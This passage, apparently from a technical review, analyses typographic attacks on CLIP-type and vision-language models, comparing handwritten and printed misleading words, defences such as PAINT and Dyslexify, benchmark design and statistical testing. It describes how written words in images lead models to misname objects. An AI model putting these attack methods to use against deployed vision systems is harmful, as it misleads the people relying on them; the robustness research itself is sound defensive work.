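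The training data made a large difference. One group of ViT-B/16 models had the same training length but used training sets filtered in different ways from a common pool of web images. The model trained on the unfiltered pool scored 88.7% on SCAM, while the one trained on image-caption pairs that OpenAI's CLIP had rated as good matches scored 71.2%. This supports the suspicion that filtering with CLIP favours images whose captions repeat the text visible in them.

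### Results for large vision-language models

The team also asked twelve LVLMs what the picture showed, offering the object and the attack word as options (a) and (b) in random order. The table gives accuracy for most of these models.

| Model | NoSCAM | SCAM (handwriting) | SynthSCAM (print) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Llama3 8B | 98.1% | 39.5% | 44.0% |
| LLaVA 1.6 13B | 98.9% | 58.0% | 55.4% |
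| LLaVA 1.6 34B | 99.0% | 84.9% | 85.1% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 99.1% | 52.0% | 64.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 97.4% | 81.7% | 83.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 90B | 98.9% | 71.0% | 74.7% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 99.2% | 88.1% | 87.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 99.3% | 91.1% | 90.3% |
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 96.8% | 94.6% |

Across all twelve models, accuracy fell by an average of 26.6 points with handwriting and 24.2 with print. Handwriting caused the larger drop in eight models and print in the other four. Gemma 3 12B accounts for over 40% of the average difference between the two attacks, so these results are weak evidence that handwriting is the stronger attack on LVLMs in general.

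The LLaVA models in the table all use the same image encoder, a CLIP model from OpenAI. On its own, that encoder does 7 points worse with print than with handwriting. LLaVA 1.6 13B also does worse with print, but LLaVA-Llama3 does worse with handwriting, so the encoder alone doesn't determine which kind of text an LVLM does worse with.

An experiment by Westerhoff and colleagues points the same way. They trained a LLaVA model with an encoder that scores 74.8% on SCAM by itself, compared with 33.9% for OpenAI's encoder. The new LLaVA scored 45.5% on SCAM, lower than the 54.7% of the original, which uses OpenAI's encoder. It was also worse at recognising the objects on NoSCAM (89.7% against 97.2%), so the new combination may just have needed more tuning. One pair of models isn't enough to determine how much the encoder matters, but the results show that a CLIP-type model's score is a poor guide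 to that of an LVLM built on it.

All of these LVLMs date from 2025 or earlier, so the results can't show how well the models of late 2026 resist either kind of text, or whether print and handwriting still affect them about equally.

### Three meanings of "just as effective"

Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that synthetic attacks are "just as effective as real-world ones" and a reliable proxy for them. *Not What You Asked For*, the study of household robots, already cites their paper, SCAM, as establishing that synthetic attacks closely mirror handwritten ones. But the claim could mean that both kinds of attack fool a model on the same images, that they rank models in the same order, or that they lower accuracy by the same amount, and the data support these interpretations to different degrees.

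For the first meaning, the team counted how often each attack succeeded on the same scene. The table gives the average number of scenes per model. The CLIP-type figures cover the 87 models that scored over 90% on NoSCAM.

| | CLIP-type models | LVLMs |
|---|---|---|
| Both attacks fail | 648 | 741 |
| Only print succeeds | 154 | 96 |
| Only handwriting succeeds | 18 | 124 |
| Both attacks succeed | 341 | 201 |

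For CLIP-type models, synthetic and photographed attacks have the same outcome on average in 989 (648 + 341) of 1,161 scenes, or 85%. (The total is one short of 1,162 because the averages are rounded.) For LVLMs, the outcomes match in 942 of 1,162 scenes, or 81%.

Some of this agreement would occur even if the attacks had nothing in common. A model that is right on 90% of the images under each attack would agree with itself on at least 80% of them. If *h* is a model's accuracy with handwriting and *p* its accuracy with print, and its errors under the two are unrelated, then

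expected agreement = h × p + (1 − h) × (1 − p)

This averages about 57% across the CLIP-type models and 66% across the LVLMs. The observed agreement is 28 points higher for the CLIP-type models but only 15 points higher for the LVLMs.

CLIP-type models and LVLMs also differ in how often the two attacks succeed on the same scenes. When handwriting fools a CLIP-type model, print fools it on the same scene 95% of the time, and print also succeeds on scenes where handwriting fails. For LVLMs the figure is 62%, so a printed test would miss more than a third of the scenes on which handwriting misleads an LVLM.

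It is unclear how closely a perfect synthetic substitute should match photographed attacks in which scenes fool a model, since even photographed notes with the same words in two people's handwriting would not fool it on exactly the same scenes. Photographing some of the scenes again with notes written by another person would give a fair standard of comparison.

### Ranking the models

Models rank in much the same order on synthetic attacks as on photographed ones. The linear correlation between accuracy on SCAM, which uses photographed attacks, and on SynthSCAM, its synthetic counterpart, is 0.93 across the 87 CLIP-type models and 0.98 across the twelve LVLMs.

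SCAM and SynthSCAM share their scenes and attack words, which might inflate the correlation between them. RTA-100 is a better check because different people photographed it, using different objects. Across the same 87 models, accuracy on RTA-100 correlates at 0.96 with accuracy on SCAM and at 0.94 with accuracy on SynthSCAM. SynthSCAM's printed words therefore predict a model's accuracy on new photographs almost as well as SCAM's handwritten ones do.

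A high correlation over models that range from 20% to 90% can still hide large errors for individual models. OpenAI's own CLIP models are the clearest case:

| OpenAI model | Input width in pixels | Handwriting | Print | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RN50 | 224 | 36.61% | 22.39% | 14.22 |
| RN50x4 | 288 | 32.90% | 26.36% | 6.54 |
| RN50x16 | 384 | 37.12% | 34.19% | 2.93 |
| RN50x64 | 448 | 32.04% | 31.78% | 0.26 |
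| ViT-B/32 | 224 | 60.81% | 33.59% | 27.22 |
| ViT-B/16 | 224 | 39.71% | 20.24% | 19.47 |
| ViT-L/14 | 224 | 40.14% | 26.61% | 13.53 |
| ViT-L/14 | 336 | 33.85% | 26.44% | 7.41 |

ViT-B/32 and RN50x64 look about equally vulnerable to printed text, but ViT-B/32 does 29 points better against handwriting. It also does 16 points better on RTA-100, so its advantage isn't limited to SCAM's notes.

The most likely reason is that the models that are worse at reading text can recognize Roboto but not hurried handwriting. A note 100 pixels wide in a 512-pixel image is only 44 pixels wide after the image is resized to 224 pixels, which leaves about five pixels for each letter of an eight-letter word. The two ViT-L/14 models differ mainly in input size, and the one with the larger input nearly halves the difference between handwriting and print. The RN50 series shows the same trend, although its networks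 also get larger as the input size increases.

Westerhoff and colleagues also found that accuracy falls as the note takes up more of the picture. This fits the same explanation, but a large note usually means a close-up, which also changes how much of the object is visible.

### The size of the drop

The claim of equal effectiveness is wrong for CLIP-type models if it refers to the size of the drop in accuracy. Printed text lowered accuracy more than handwriting did for 86 of the 87 models, and the drop was about 40% larger on average. Tests with printed text will therefore overestimate how often a handwritten note would mislead a CLIP model.

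For LVLMs the average drops are close, but the averages hide individual differences in both directions. Gemma 3 12B lost 47 points to handwriting and 34 to print. GPT-4o lost 2.7 points to handwriting and 4.9 to print, which are both small but differ by a factor of nearly two. (Differences this small also raise the question of sampling error.)

If the size of the effect matters, it makes sense to run the large synthetic test and photograph a smaller sample of the same scenes. The photographs show how far off the synthetic figure is for each model. A single correction factor won't work, because the difference in the table above ranges from 0.3 to 27 points.

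### What else differs between the versions

The difference between SCAM and SynthSCAM may not be due to the font alone, because the two also differ in the surface of the note. Real paper has shading, creases and perhaps a shadow, while the painted note is a flat patch of colour with the word printed on it. The team describes matching only the colour of the ink, so letter size and stroke width may differ as well.

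Cutting the handwritten strokes out of the photograph and pasting them onto the painted note would separate the effect of the paint from that of the lettering. If accuracy is then the same as in the original photograph, the paint doesn't matter and the font explains the difference. Photographing a word printed on real paper would test whether the camera and lighting make print less effective.

NoSCAM is a blank-note control rather than a strictly clean set of images, because nobody photographed the scenes without a note. This limitation hardly matters here for the 87 better models. They average 98.7% on NoSCAM with two answers to choose from, so the blank note can't be lowering their accuracy much.

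### Models that did better with the writing

Nine of the twelve weakly trained models scored slightly higher on SCAM than on NoSCAM. One ViT-B/32 got 89.15% right with the handwriting painted over and 90.78% with it visible, a difference of 19 images. It scored higher still, 91.47%, when synthetic text replaced the handwriting.

The gains could be due to chance. They are all under two points, and the models are less independent than they seem because they were trained on overlapping data and tested on the same photographs. A lucky set of borderline images could raise several models' scores at once.

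The blank patch could also be the cause. A plain coloured rectangle next to a lamp might look slightly more like a flag or a door, which are both attack words, and adding letters might make it look like a note again. The paint can't always be harmful, because SynthSCAM has the same paint and the model did well there.

Or the writing might help the model identify the object. Most of the objects are household goods, while the attack words include lions, zebras, trucks and highways. A model that can't read might still have learned that pictures with lettering tend to show products, which would favour the right answer. To test this, a researcher could score the same images against a wrong name that isn't written on the note. If the writing still helps, its effect doesn't depend on the particular word. The published accuracies don't favour any of these explanations.

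### Defences can change places

SynthSCAM resembles its photographs much more closely than most synthetic tests do, because its words are on real notes beside the objects. The good correlation found with it may not extend to words printed straight across a picture. Azuma and Matsui found that PAINT gained more than Defense-Prefix on such overlays but less on photographs.

They also tested the defence of Materzyńska and colleagues, who trained a matrix to project CLIP's vectors into a smaller space. The training keeps a picture's projected vector close to that of the same picture with a word printed on it, so the projection discards much of the information about spelling. The table shows accuracy for ViT-B/32.

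| | Clean images | Printed overlays | Disentangling | PAINT's photographs | RTA-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 61.6% | 34.6% | 43.3% | 50.0% | 47.2% |
| Projection | 49.5% | 37.4% | 77.8% | 55.5% | 57.6% |
| PAINT | 59.6% | 49.9% | 53.2% | 58.2% | 53.6% |
| Defense-Prefix | 60.9% | 44.2% | 71.9% | 63.6% | 58.0% |

PAINT is the worst of the three defences on two of the photographed sets. The projection ranks last on overlays, partly because it damages recognition in general, as its 12-point loss on clean images shows. It ranks second, ahead of Defense-Prefix, when the defences are compared by their drop from clean images to overlays. PAINT ranks first on overlays by either measure, so general damage to recognition doesn't explain why it falls behind on photographs.

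Training on printed text can still help against handwriting. In their own tests, Ilharco and colleagues tuned a ViT-L/14 on printed overlays and raised its accuracy on their 110 photographs by 41 points, although it had not seen the photographed classes in training. The version of PAINT in the table gained only 8 points on the same photographs, but it used a smaller model and different training images, so its result may not be typical. Even so, anyone choosing a defence should test it on photographs before trusting a ranking based on overlays.

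### The same question about corruptions

Earlier research on noise, blur and other corruptions was more pessimistic. In 2020 Rohan Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions, some synthetic and some natural. They found that robustness to synthetic changes carried over to natural ones only weakly, if at all.

They did not simply correlate the scores, because a better classifier tends to do better on every kind of image. They first predicted each model's accuracy on the changed images from its accuracy on standard ones:

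effective robustness = accuracy on changed images − accuracy predicted from standard images

A model has effective robustness only if it beats that prediction. The same objection is weak against the SCAM correlations. Nearly all of the 87 models score between 96% and 100% on NoSCAM, so differences in general accuracy can't explain why their SCAM scores range from 32% to 92%.

Later work qualified the result for corruptions. In 2021 Laugros, Caplier and Ospici found that a selection of corruptions balanced across different kinds predicts natural robustness better than the usual benchmarks do. The same year, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues reported that gains on artificial tests can carry over to real changes, including blur in the original photographs.

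These findings may differ because each group used different natural changes. Many of those in the 2020 study, such as newly collected test photographs and objects in unusual positions, have little to do with noise or blur. Synthetic blur resembles real blur much more closely, and SynthSCAM resembles a handwritten note more closely still. How well a synthetic test predicts a natural one seems to depend mostly on whether both change the same thing.

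For text overlays, the missing comparison would be easy to make. A benchmark designer could photograph 200 objects with and without a handwritten note, use the usual script to overlay text on the photos without one, and check whether models and defences rank in the same order on both sets of attacks.

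## Does the score measure robustness or something else?

Whether the attacks are printed or photographed, the tester has to decide which answers a model can give, how to word the question and what counts as correct. These decisions can create or hide an effect even when the images are flawless.

### Two answers or a hundred

In SCAM, a CLIP-type model only has to choose between the object and the word on the note, and most models get about 99% right when the note is blank. The five models that Hufe and colleagues tested get 74% to 85% of the clean images right when they choose among the 100 class names of ImageNet-100. The photographs also differ, but much of the gap must come from having 99 wrong options instead of one.

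The list of answers also determines which errors count. In this invented example, both photographs show a clock and the attack word is "taxi":

| Photograph | Similarity to "clock" | To "barometer" | To "taxi" | Choice of two | Choice of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, clean | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.19 | Right | Wrong |
| A, altered | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.25 | Wrong | Wrong |
| B, clean | 0.27 | 0.25 | 0.20 | Right | Right |
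| B, altered | 0.23 | 0.24 | 0.22 | Right | Wrong |

The word misleads the model on photograph A, but only the two-way test records a new error, because with 100 names the model had already mistaken the clock for a barometer before the word was added. On photograph B, the text mainly hides part of the clock. This produces an error in the 100-name test but not in the two-way test, because "barometer" isn't one of the two options.

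A test with two labels, one for the object and one for the written word, mostly measures whether the model scores the word above the object. A test with a long list of labels is closer to how people use a classifier. CLIP computes each label's similarity to the image separately, so a tester can calculate both scores from a single run.

For an LVLM, the two-way format puts the attack word in both the question and the picture. The model might choose "taxi" partly because the two strings match. An open question such as "What is this?" removes the match, but somebody has to decide whether an answer like "timepiece" is correct.

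### The order of the options

An LVLM may also pick an option because it comes first or has a particular letter. Suppose a model recognises the object in 500 of 1,000 attacked images, picks the written word in 200, and defaults to (a) in the other 300. It scores 80% if the object is always (a), 50% if the object is always (b), and about 65% if the order is random. It rarely defaults to (a) on clean images, so its clean score would be near 100% in all three cases and wouldn't reveal the bias.

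Westerhoff and colleagues print SCAM's prompt with the clock as (a) and the taxi as (b), and they don't mention shuffling the options when they describe the evaluation. The README in their code repository lists the evaluation scripts but not the option order. The order should therefore be treated as unknown, although the previous section described it as random. If the object always came first, some of the LVLMs' scores under attack could be too high or too low, depending on which letter each model tends to choose. Asking every question in both orders would show whether letter preference affects the scores, because a model that answers by content chooses the same item both times.

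### The wording of the question

Warning an LVLM about the attack seems to do little to protect it. When Westerhoff and colleagues added "Do not get fooled by typographic attacks" to their prompt, the models remained about as vulnerable as before.

More elaborate prompts have had larger but less consistent effects. Cheng and colleagues reduced LLaVA's accuracy drop by asking for a visual description first. *Read or Ignore* (Waseda, Yamabe and colleagues, 2025) tested a two-step prompt of this kind on six LVLMs, using new images. Accuracy under attack rose by 14.6 points for Llama 3.2 Vision but fell by 8.4 points for Qwen3-VL.

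Their result for LLaVA-1.5-7B shows how a smaller accuracy drop can be misleading. The prompt lowered accuracy under attack from 73.7% to 71.4%, but it lowered accuracy on clean images even more, from 93.5% to 86.1%. As a result, the drop caused by the attack shrank from 19.8 points to 14.7.

The wording of a prompt can also change a model's score when there is no attack. *Language-Instructed Vision Embeddings for Controllable and Generalizable Perception* (Mao, Lin and Chu, 2026) presents LIVE, an image encoder that takes a written instruction along with the picture. One version scored 49.32% on ImageNet without an instruction and 68.18% with "Classify the main object." This 19-point difference is as large as many typographic effects, so a tester who changes the prompt between the clean and attacked images could easily mistake the prompt's effect for the effect of the text in the image.

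### Models that cannot read

A model can also show no accuracy drop because it can't read the attack word. SCAM includes models trained on the same unfiltered pool of web images at four scales, but their architectures also differ, so the amount of data isn't the only difference between them.

| Image–caption pairs seen in training | Architecture | Blank note | Handwriting | Print |
|---|---|---|---|---|
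| 13 million | ViT-B/32 | 74.7% | 74.3% | 74.0% |
| 128 million | ViT-B/32 | 88.1% | 89.8% | 90.7% |
| About 1 billion | ViT-B/16 | 98.0% | 88.7% | 81.7% |
| About 13 billion | ViT-L/14 | 99.5% | 74.7% | 68.6% |

The smallest and largest models have almost the same score with handwriting, for opposite reasons. The smallest does about as well as a model that recognises half of the objects and guesses the rest, with or without the writing. The largest recognises nearly every object but often gives the written word as its answer. The second model ranks first of the four both by accuracy under attack and by the size of the drop in accuracy. Neither ranking would help someone who needs a capable model that resists misleading text.

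The other five models trained on 13 million pairs behave like the first. Across all six, accuracy ranges from 72.7% to 76.3% with a blank note and from 73.2% to 76.6% with handwriting. The attack doesn't work on these models because they can't read well enough for the words to mislead them. Their scores could have been lower, since a model that can read may fall far below 50% in a two-way choice, as OpenAI's models do.

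A short reading test would identify such models. For each photograph, the tester asks the model to choose between the word on the note and a word from another photograph. A model that can't read will be right about half the time. Repeating the test on the blank-note version shows whether the scene itself favours one of the words.

### Adjusting for clean accuracy

Taori and colleagues' effective robustness removes one part of this problem because it accounts for each model's clean accuracy. It relies on a prediction from a trend fitted to many ordinary models.

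Hufe and colleagues' five undefended models are a small example. A straight line fitted to their clean and attacked scores on ImageNet-100 predicts 54.1% under attack for a model with ViT-g's clean accuracy of 83.2%. ViT-g actually scores 46.7%, so its effective robustness is −7.4 points, meaning it is more vulnerable than its clean accuracy would suggest.

Taori and colleagues fitted their trend on a stretched scale, because accuracy can't go above 100%. If *p* is the accuracy as a fraction, the scale uses

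logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p))

On this scale, going from 98% to 99% counts for about 18 times as much as going from 50% to 51%. This makes sense because the first step halves the number of errors.

The result depends heavily on which models define the trend. Without ViT-bigG, the line in the example predicts only 51.0% for ViT-g, whose effective robustness changes from −7.4 to −4.3. Five models are far too few for a real analysis, but a large collection has the same weakness if many of its models are closely related.

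On SCAM the adjustment hardly works. The better models' clean scores are too similar to predict much, so adjusting for them would barely change the ranking. Including the weakly trained models would make the adjustment worse, because the trend would then reflect whether a model can read.

A defence can also increase effective robustness while making the model less accurate under attack. Suppose ordinary models lose 20 points under attack whatever their clean accuracy. LLaVA-1.5-7B with the two-step prompt should then score 66.1% under attack. It scores 71.4%, so its effective robustness is 5.3 points, but the prompt lowers its accuracy under attack by 2.3 points. Taori and colleagues call this change in accuracy under attack relative robustness. A useful defence should improve both measures.

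Neither measure can show why a model does better than predicted. The model may have learned to ignore misleading text, or it may just read poorly, and only a reading test can distinguish the two.

### RIO-Bench

Waseda and colleagues built RIO-Bench to test both abilities on the same scenes. They started from TextVQA, a set of photographs with questions about the text in them. The photographs come from Open Images, which lists the objects in each picture, so every scene can have one question about an object and one about its text. Each question comes with a clean image and attacked versions of it. The evaluation set has 3,166 scenes.

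The object question has an open form and a multiple-choice form with four shuffled options. The three wrong options come from a tree of object classes. One shares a parent with the right answer, one shares a grandparent, and one is a more distant relative. A script prints one of these three on the photograph, which gives the hard, medium and easy levels of attack. Since the four options are the same at every level, a difference between levels can't come from the options.

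The script chooses the letter size (24 to 32 pixels), colour and position at random, but rejects positions that overlap text already in the scene. In a test of reading, a word printed over a shop sign would make the question about the sign unanswerable. The rule doesn't stop the word from covering the object, however, and there is no blank or scrambled control, so some of the drop in score may come from the object being hidden.

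For the text questions, a language model writes a short phrase that contradicts the correct answer, such as "Go" for a sign that reads "Stop". The script places the phrase at a middle distance from the relevant text (hard) or far from it (easy). The designers dropped the nearest positions because, at that distance, even people might not know which text the question meant.

On the object questions, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 93.5% on clean images and 75.9%, 73.7% and 71.5% on the easy, medium and hard attacks. The table gives averages over the three attack levels for all six models, ordered by how well they read text. Object scores are for multiple choice.

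| Model | Objects, clean | Objects, attacked | Reading, clean | Reading, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 93.5% | 73.7% | 49.5% | 45.1% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 92.5% | 68.3% | 54.5% | 49.7% |
| Llama 3.2 Vision 11B | 95.5% | 59.2% | 65.5% | 56.2% |
| SmolVLM-2B | 92.1% | 51.3% | 72.3% | 66.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 96.1% | 72.4% | 84.0% | 78.9% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 96.9% | 65.9% | 84.6% | 78.1% |

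LLaVA-1.5-7B has the smallest drop on objects but is also the worst at reading text, so an object test alone would have made its poor reading look like robustness. But Qwen3-VL reads far better and loses only 4 points more, so a model can read well without being easy to mislead.

The reading scores depend partly on how a model phrases its answers. Ten people answered each text question, and a model gets full marks only if its answer matches those of at least three people. A model that replies with a whole sentence can lose marks even if it read the text correctly. Llama's reading score rose from 65.5% to 81.3% after brief further training, perhaps because the training taught it to give short answers.

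The design isn't quite fully crossed, because the object question and the text question use attacked images with different added words. Asking both questions about each attacked image would be stricter and would also give a joint score, the share of images on which the model answers both correctly. With separate averages of 73.7% and 45.1%, the joint score could be anywhere from about 19% to 45%.

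### A defence that ignores text

Waseda and colleagues also used RIO-Bench to train defences. The first, which they call Ignore-Text Robust Training, gives the model 16,000 object questions with misleading text. The second replaces half of these with text questions under attack. The results for LLaVA-1.5-7B are:

| Version of the model | Objects, clean | Objects, attacked | Reading, clean | Reading, attacked |
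|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 93.5% | 73.7% | 49.5% | 45.1% |
| Two-step prompt | 86.1% | 71.4% | 46.1% | 42.1% |
| Trained on object questions | 97.6% | 98.1% | 30.3% | 22.6% |
| Trained on both kinds | 97.4% | 97.9% | 53.3% | 53.3% |

The two trained versions look equally good when judged only on objects, but the first has lost nearly two fifths of its reading score. The larger LLaVA's reading score fell further, from 54.5% to 15.3%, while Qwen2.5-VL's fell by only 3.7 points.

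Some of this loss may come from the narrow range of training questions rather than from weaker reading. The first version was trained only on object questions, so it may have learned to answer every question with the name of an object. In one example, it answered "computer monitor" when the correct answer was "iMac", the text on the computer. Llama's results also suggest that reading ability can survive. After the same training, its reading score fell by 7 points on RIO-Bench but rose by 11 on average across four sets of diagrams, charts and documents. The missing control is a model trained on the same object questions without added text. If its reading score fell as much, the cause would be the narrow range of questions, not the training to ignore text.

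### When the printed word is always wrong

Both trained versions of LLaVA-1.5-7B score slightly higher on attacked images than on clean ones. Ignoring the text can't explain this, because a model that ignored the text completely would do equally well on both, or a little worse where the word covers the object.

The likely reason is that the printed word is always one of the wrong options, so a model can learn to read the word and rule out that option. This should help most with hard words, because they name the objects most similar to the right answer, which are the easiest to mistake for it. The results for the first defence fit this explanation well. Its accuracy is 97.6% on clean images and with easy words, 97.7% with medium words and 98.9% with hard ones. Qwen2.5-VL's accuracy also rises, from 98.4% on clean images to 99.7% with hard words.

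Another experiment suggests the same thing. Waseda and colleagues repeated the mixed training but updated only the image encoder or only the language model. When they updated only the language model, LLaVA-1.5-7B reached 97.8% on attacked images, again slightly above its clean score of 97.2%. When they updated only the encoder, it reached 83.8%, well below its clean score of 90.8%. They conclude that whether the model uses text depends mainly on the language model. But the language model is also the only part that receives the answer options, so only it could rule one out.

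A tester could check this by printing the correct label on some of the test images. The accuracy of a model that ignores text would not change, but a model that has learned to avoid printed names would start to get these images wrong. This could matter in use, since the words on real packages are usually accurate.

Training on both kinds of question leaves a similar doubt about reading, because the misleading phrases for the text questions are white with a black outline and the model may have learned to disregard lettering in that style. Results on object attacks from Cheng and colleagues' dataset give some evidence that the training transfers. It raised accuracy under these attacks from 62.2% to 91.7% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, but only from 48.5% to 62.5% for the larger LLaVA. A comparable test for the text questions would need misleading text in other fonts and colours.

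### How CLIP affects the marking

CLIP helps to mark RIO-Bench's open answers, and this makes the hard attacks look more harmful than they are. The software finds the five class names closest to the model's answer according to CLIP's text encoder. For each image, the score is

score = (1 if a correct name is among the five) − (1 if the attack word is among the five)

Suppose the photograph shows a cat, the printed word is "dog", and the model answers "cat". "Dog" may well be among the five names closest to "cat". If it is, the score is 0 even though the model answered correctly.

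The published results suggest that this happens often. The six untrained models' open-answer scores fall by 13 to 18 points from the medium level to the hard level. The twelve trained versions' scores fall by 13 to 16 points, even though eleven of them do better on hard words than on medium ones in multiple choice. So the scoring formula probably causes most of the fall. The multiple-choice results still support Waseda and colleagues' claim that similar words mislead untrained models more, but the effect there is smaller, from 2 points for the LLaVA models to 10 for Qwen2.5-VL. Applying the same penalty to answers about the clean images, which don't have the word printed on them, would show how much of the fall comes from the formula.

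CLIP is also used to select the label that counts as the right answer to each multiple-choice question. Most photographs in Open Images have several labels, so the designers remove general labels such as "animal" when a more specific one exists, favour labels from the specific levels of the class tree, and take the remaining label with the highest CLIP similarity. CLIP can choose only among objects already listed for the photograph, so it shouldn't often produce a false answer, but it can influence which object the question is about.

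CLIP can read text in images, and TextVQA's photographs were chosen for their text. If a man is holding a bottle labelled "beer", the label may lead CLIP to prefer "beer" to "man". A model could then answer the object question by reading the label. Because the attack never covers existing text, that clue remains in the attacked image and may partly offset the misleading word. The measured drop would then be too small, and a defence that ignores text would lose a clue that other models keep.

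Choosing the object that CLIP recognises most easily could also favour LVLMs with a CLIP encoder, such as LLaVA. Any such advantage is too small to put LLaVA ahead, since both Qwen models score higher on clean images. The designers could measure the effect of using CLIP to choose the label by picking it at random instead and seeing whether the results change. They could also use TextVQA's text annotations to find photographs whose existing text names the answer, and report separate scores for them.

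### What other defences cost in reading

Hufe and colleagues measured how much Dyslexify reduces CLIP models' ability to read. They had the models choose the right word from a short list for each image in IIIT5K, a set of pictures of single words.

| Model | Reading before | Reading after | Gain on attacked ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 55.5% | 25.0% | 19.9 points |
| ViT-L | 65.8% | 35.5% | 20.3 points |
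| ViT-H | 63.5% | 51.3% | 21.3 points |
| ViT-g | 65.1% | 51.4% | 22.1 points |
| ViT-bigG | 74.8% | 54.5% | 16.7 points |

With a longer list of words, the losses ranged from 8.6 to 20.5 points. Hufe and colleagues therefore recommend the defence only where the danger from misleading text outweighs the benefit of reading.

With Dyslexify, ViT-H gained slightly more robustness than ViT-B and lost less than half as much reading ability, so the gain isn't simply proportional to the loss. Blurring beat Dyslexify on attacked ImageNet-100, but it would do very badly on this reading test because it removes whatever text the detector finds. Dyslexify could therefore be the better defence for a user who needs a model to both resist attacks and read text.

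The same question applies to newer defences. Liu and colleagues report that their method of switching off attention heads also raises LVLMs' accuracy under attack on RIO-Bench. To judge that gain, we also need to know how the method affects the same models' answers to the text questions.

LIVE's encoder, by contrast, receives the instruction, so it can in principle represent either the object or the text. Mao and colleagues tested both abilities on ImageNet photographs with the name of another class printed on them. When asked for the text, LIVE named it correctly in 38.99% of cases, compared with 10.48% for SigLIP 2, the ordinary encoder it started from. When told to ignore the text and name the object, LIVE scored 51.48%, compared with 48.31% for SigLIP 2.

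The instruction therefore seems much better at directing the encoder towards text than away from it. But SigLIP 2 had no instruction, so its 10.48% mostly reflects the object having a stronger influence than the word, and doesn't measure how well the model can read. The object result is also hard to interpret without the clean accuracy of both models under the same conditions. LIVE's clean score varies by 19 points with the wording, so 51.48% could mean that the printed word lowers accuracy a lot or hardly at all.

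## When is a difference between clean and altered images more than noise?

A model's score also depends on which images are in the test set. CLIP gives the same answer every time it processes the same file, so its accuracy on a fixed set of images has no random error. Uncertainty arises when a tester uses that score to estimate the model's accuracy on other photographs, objects or attack words. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, calls accuracy on the fixed set benchmark accuracy and accuracy on the wider range of cases generalized accuracy. Most claims about robustness concern generalized accuracy, so they need an error bar.

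The standard error measures how much a score would typically vary between test sets of the same size. For *n* independent images and an accuracy of *p*,

standard error = √(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

A 95% confidence interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below the score to 1.96 above it, and contains the true value for about 95% of test sets. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends reporting the standard error with every score.

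### Counting the answers that change

The error bar for an accuracy drop depends on the discordant pairs, in which the model is right on one image and wrong on the other. Let *b* be the number of pairs where only the clean image is right, and *c* the number where only the altered image is right. The drop is (b − c) ÷ n, and

standard error of the drop = √(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

The difference for each pair is 1, −1 or 0, so the average squared difference is (*b* + *c*) ÷ *n*. Subtracting the square of the average difference gives the variance. Dividing the variance by *n* and taking the square root gives the standard error.

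The same formula works for any two versions of the same scenes, such as the handwritten and printed notes of Westerhoff and colleagues. For the average CLIP-type model, only the printed note succeeded in 154 of 1,161 scenes, and only the handwritten note in 18. The gap is 136 ÷ 1,161, or 11.7 percentage points, with a standard error of 1.1 points. Ignoring the pairing and combining the standard errors of the two accuracies would give 2.0 points. Reducing that to 1.1 without pairing would take more than three times as many scenes. Pairing lowers the standard error because each scene's own difficulty cancels. These counts only illustrate the method because they are averages over 87 models, whereas a real analysis would use each model's own counts.

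McNemar's test asks whether an imbalance between *b* and *c* could be due to chance. If the alteration had no systematic effect, each discordant pair would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. The test calculates

χ² = (b − c)² ÷ (b + c)

which exceeds 3.84 only 5% of the time by chance. The SCAM averages give 107.5. With few discordant pairs, it is better to calculate the coin-toss probability exactly. Five changes in the same direction have a probability of 2 × (1/2)⁵, or 6.25%, and six have 3.1%. A net difference of five images or fewer therefore can't be significant at the 5% level, however large the test set is.

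Published accuracies give *b* − *c* but not *b* + *c*, so it can be unclear whether a difference is significant. One weakly trained ViT-B/32 got 19 more scenes right with handwriting than with a blank note. That difference is significant if at most 93 answers changed between right and wrong, but the published scores allow any odd number from 19 to 233, so *b* and *c* would have to be reported to tell.

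### What 110 photographs can resolve

The table shows how precise a single score of 70% is. The last column gives the size of a six-image difference, the smallest that could be significant.

| Test set | Images | Standard error | 95% interval | Six images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PAINT's photographs | 110 | 4.4 points | ±8.6 | 5.5 points |
| Disentangling | 180 | 3.4 points | ±6.7 | 3.3 points |
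| RTA-100 | 1,000 | 1.4 points | ±2.8 | 0.6 points |
| ImageNet-100 validation | 5,000 | 0.6 points | ±1.3 | 0.1 points |

On PAINT's photographs, Hufe and colleagues report 76.4% accuracy for Dyslexify with ViT-L and 71.8% for Defense-Prefix. That is 84 correct images against 79, and a lead of five images can't be statistically significant. Dyslexify's gain over the undefended model, from 68 correct images to 84, is significant unless the defence also turned almost as many correct answers wrong as those totals allow.

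On the other two photographed sets, Dyslexify leads Defense-Prefix by 88 images on RTA-100 but trails it by 40 on Disentangling. If the images are independent, both differences are significant even in the worst case for the test, where the two defences never fail on the same image. By contrast, Azuma and Matsui print their 58.0% on RTA-100 in bold as the best result, though it is only four images ahead of an older defence's 57.6%.

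### Do the papers use the same photographs?

Readers can use a reported accuracy to check how many images a paper tested, because the number of correct answers must be whole. Materzyńska and colleagues describe 180 photographs in their text and 200 in a figure caption. Their 49.4% fits 89 out of 180, but no whole number out of 200. Azuma and Matsui's 43.27% is 74 out of 171, which matches the smaller count they give.

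Liu and colleagues state that they used 171 photographs from this set and 110 from PAINT, but their scores fit totals of 180 and 103. For example, their 73.8% for ViT-B on PAINT is 76 out of 103, and no whole number out of 110 gives that percentage. They compare this score with Dyslexify's published 72.7%, which is 80 out of 110. If the 103 photographs are a subset of the 110, Dyslexify could have scored anything from 70.9% to 77.7% on them, so the one-point lead is weak evidence that their method is better. Their own rerun of Dyslexify is the better comparison because its score also fits 103 photographs.

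By the same arithmetic, the CLIP-type models' scores on SCAM fit a total of 1,161 scenes, while the LVLMs' scores fit 1,162. Rounding doesn't explain the lower total, so one scene was probably missing from the CLIP evaluation.

### Images that share an object or a word

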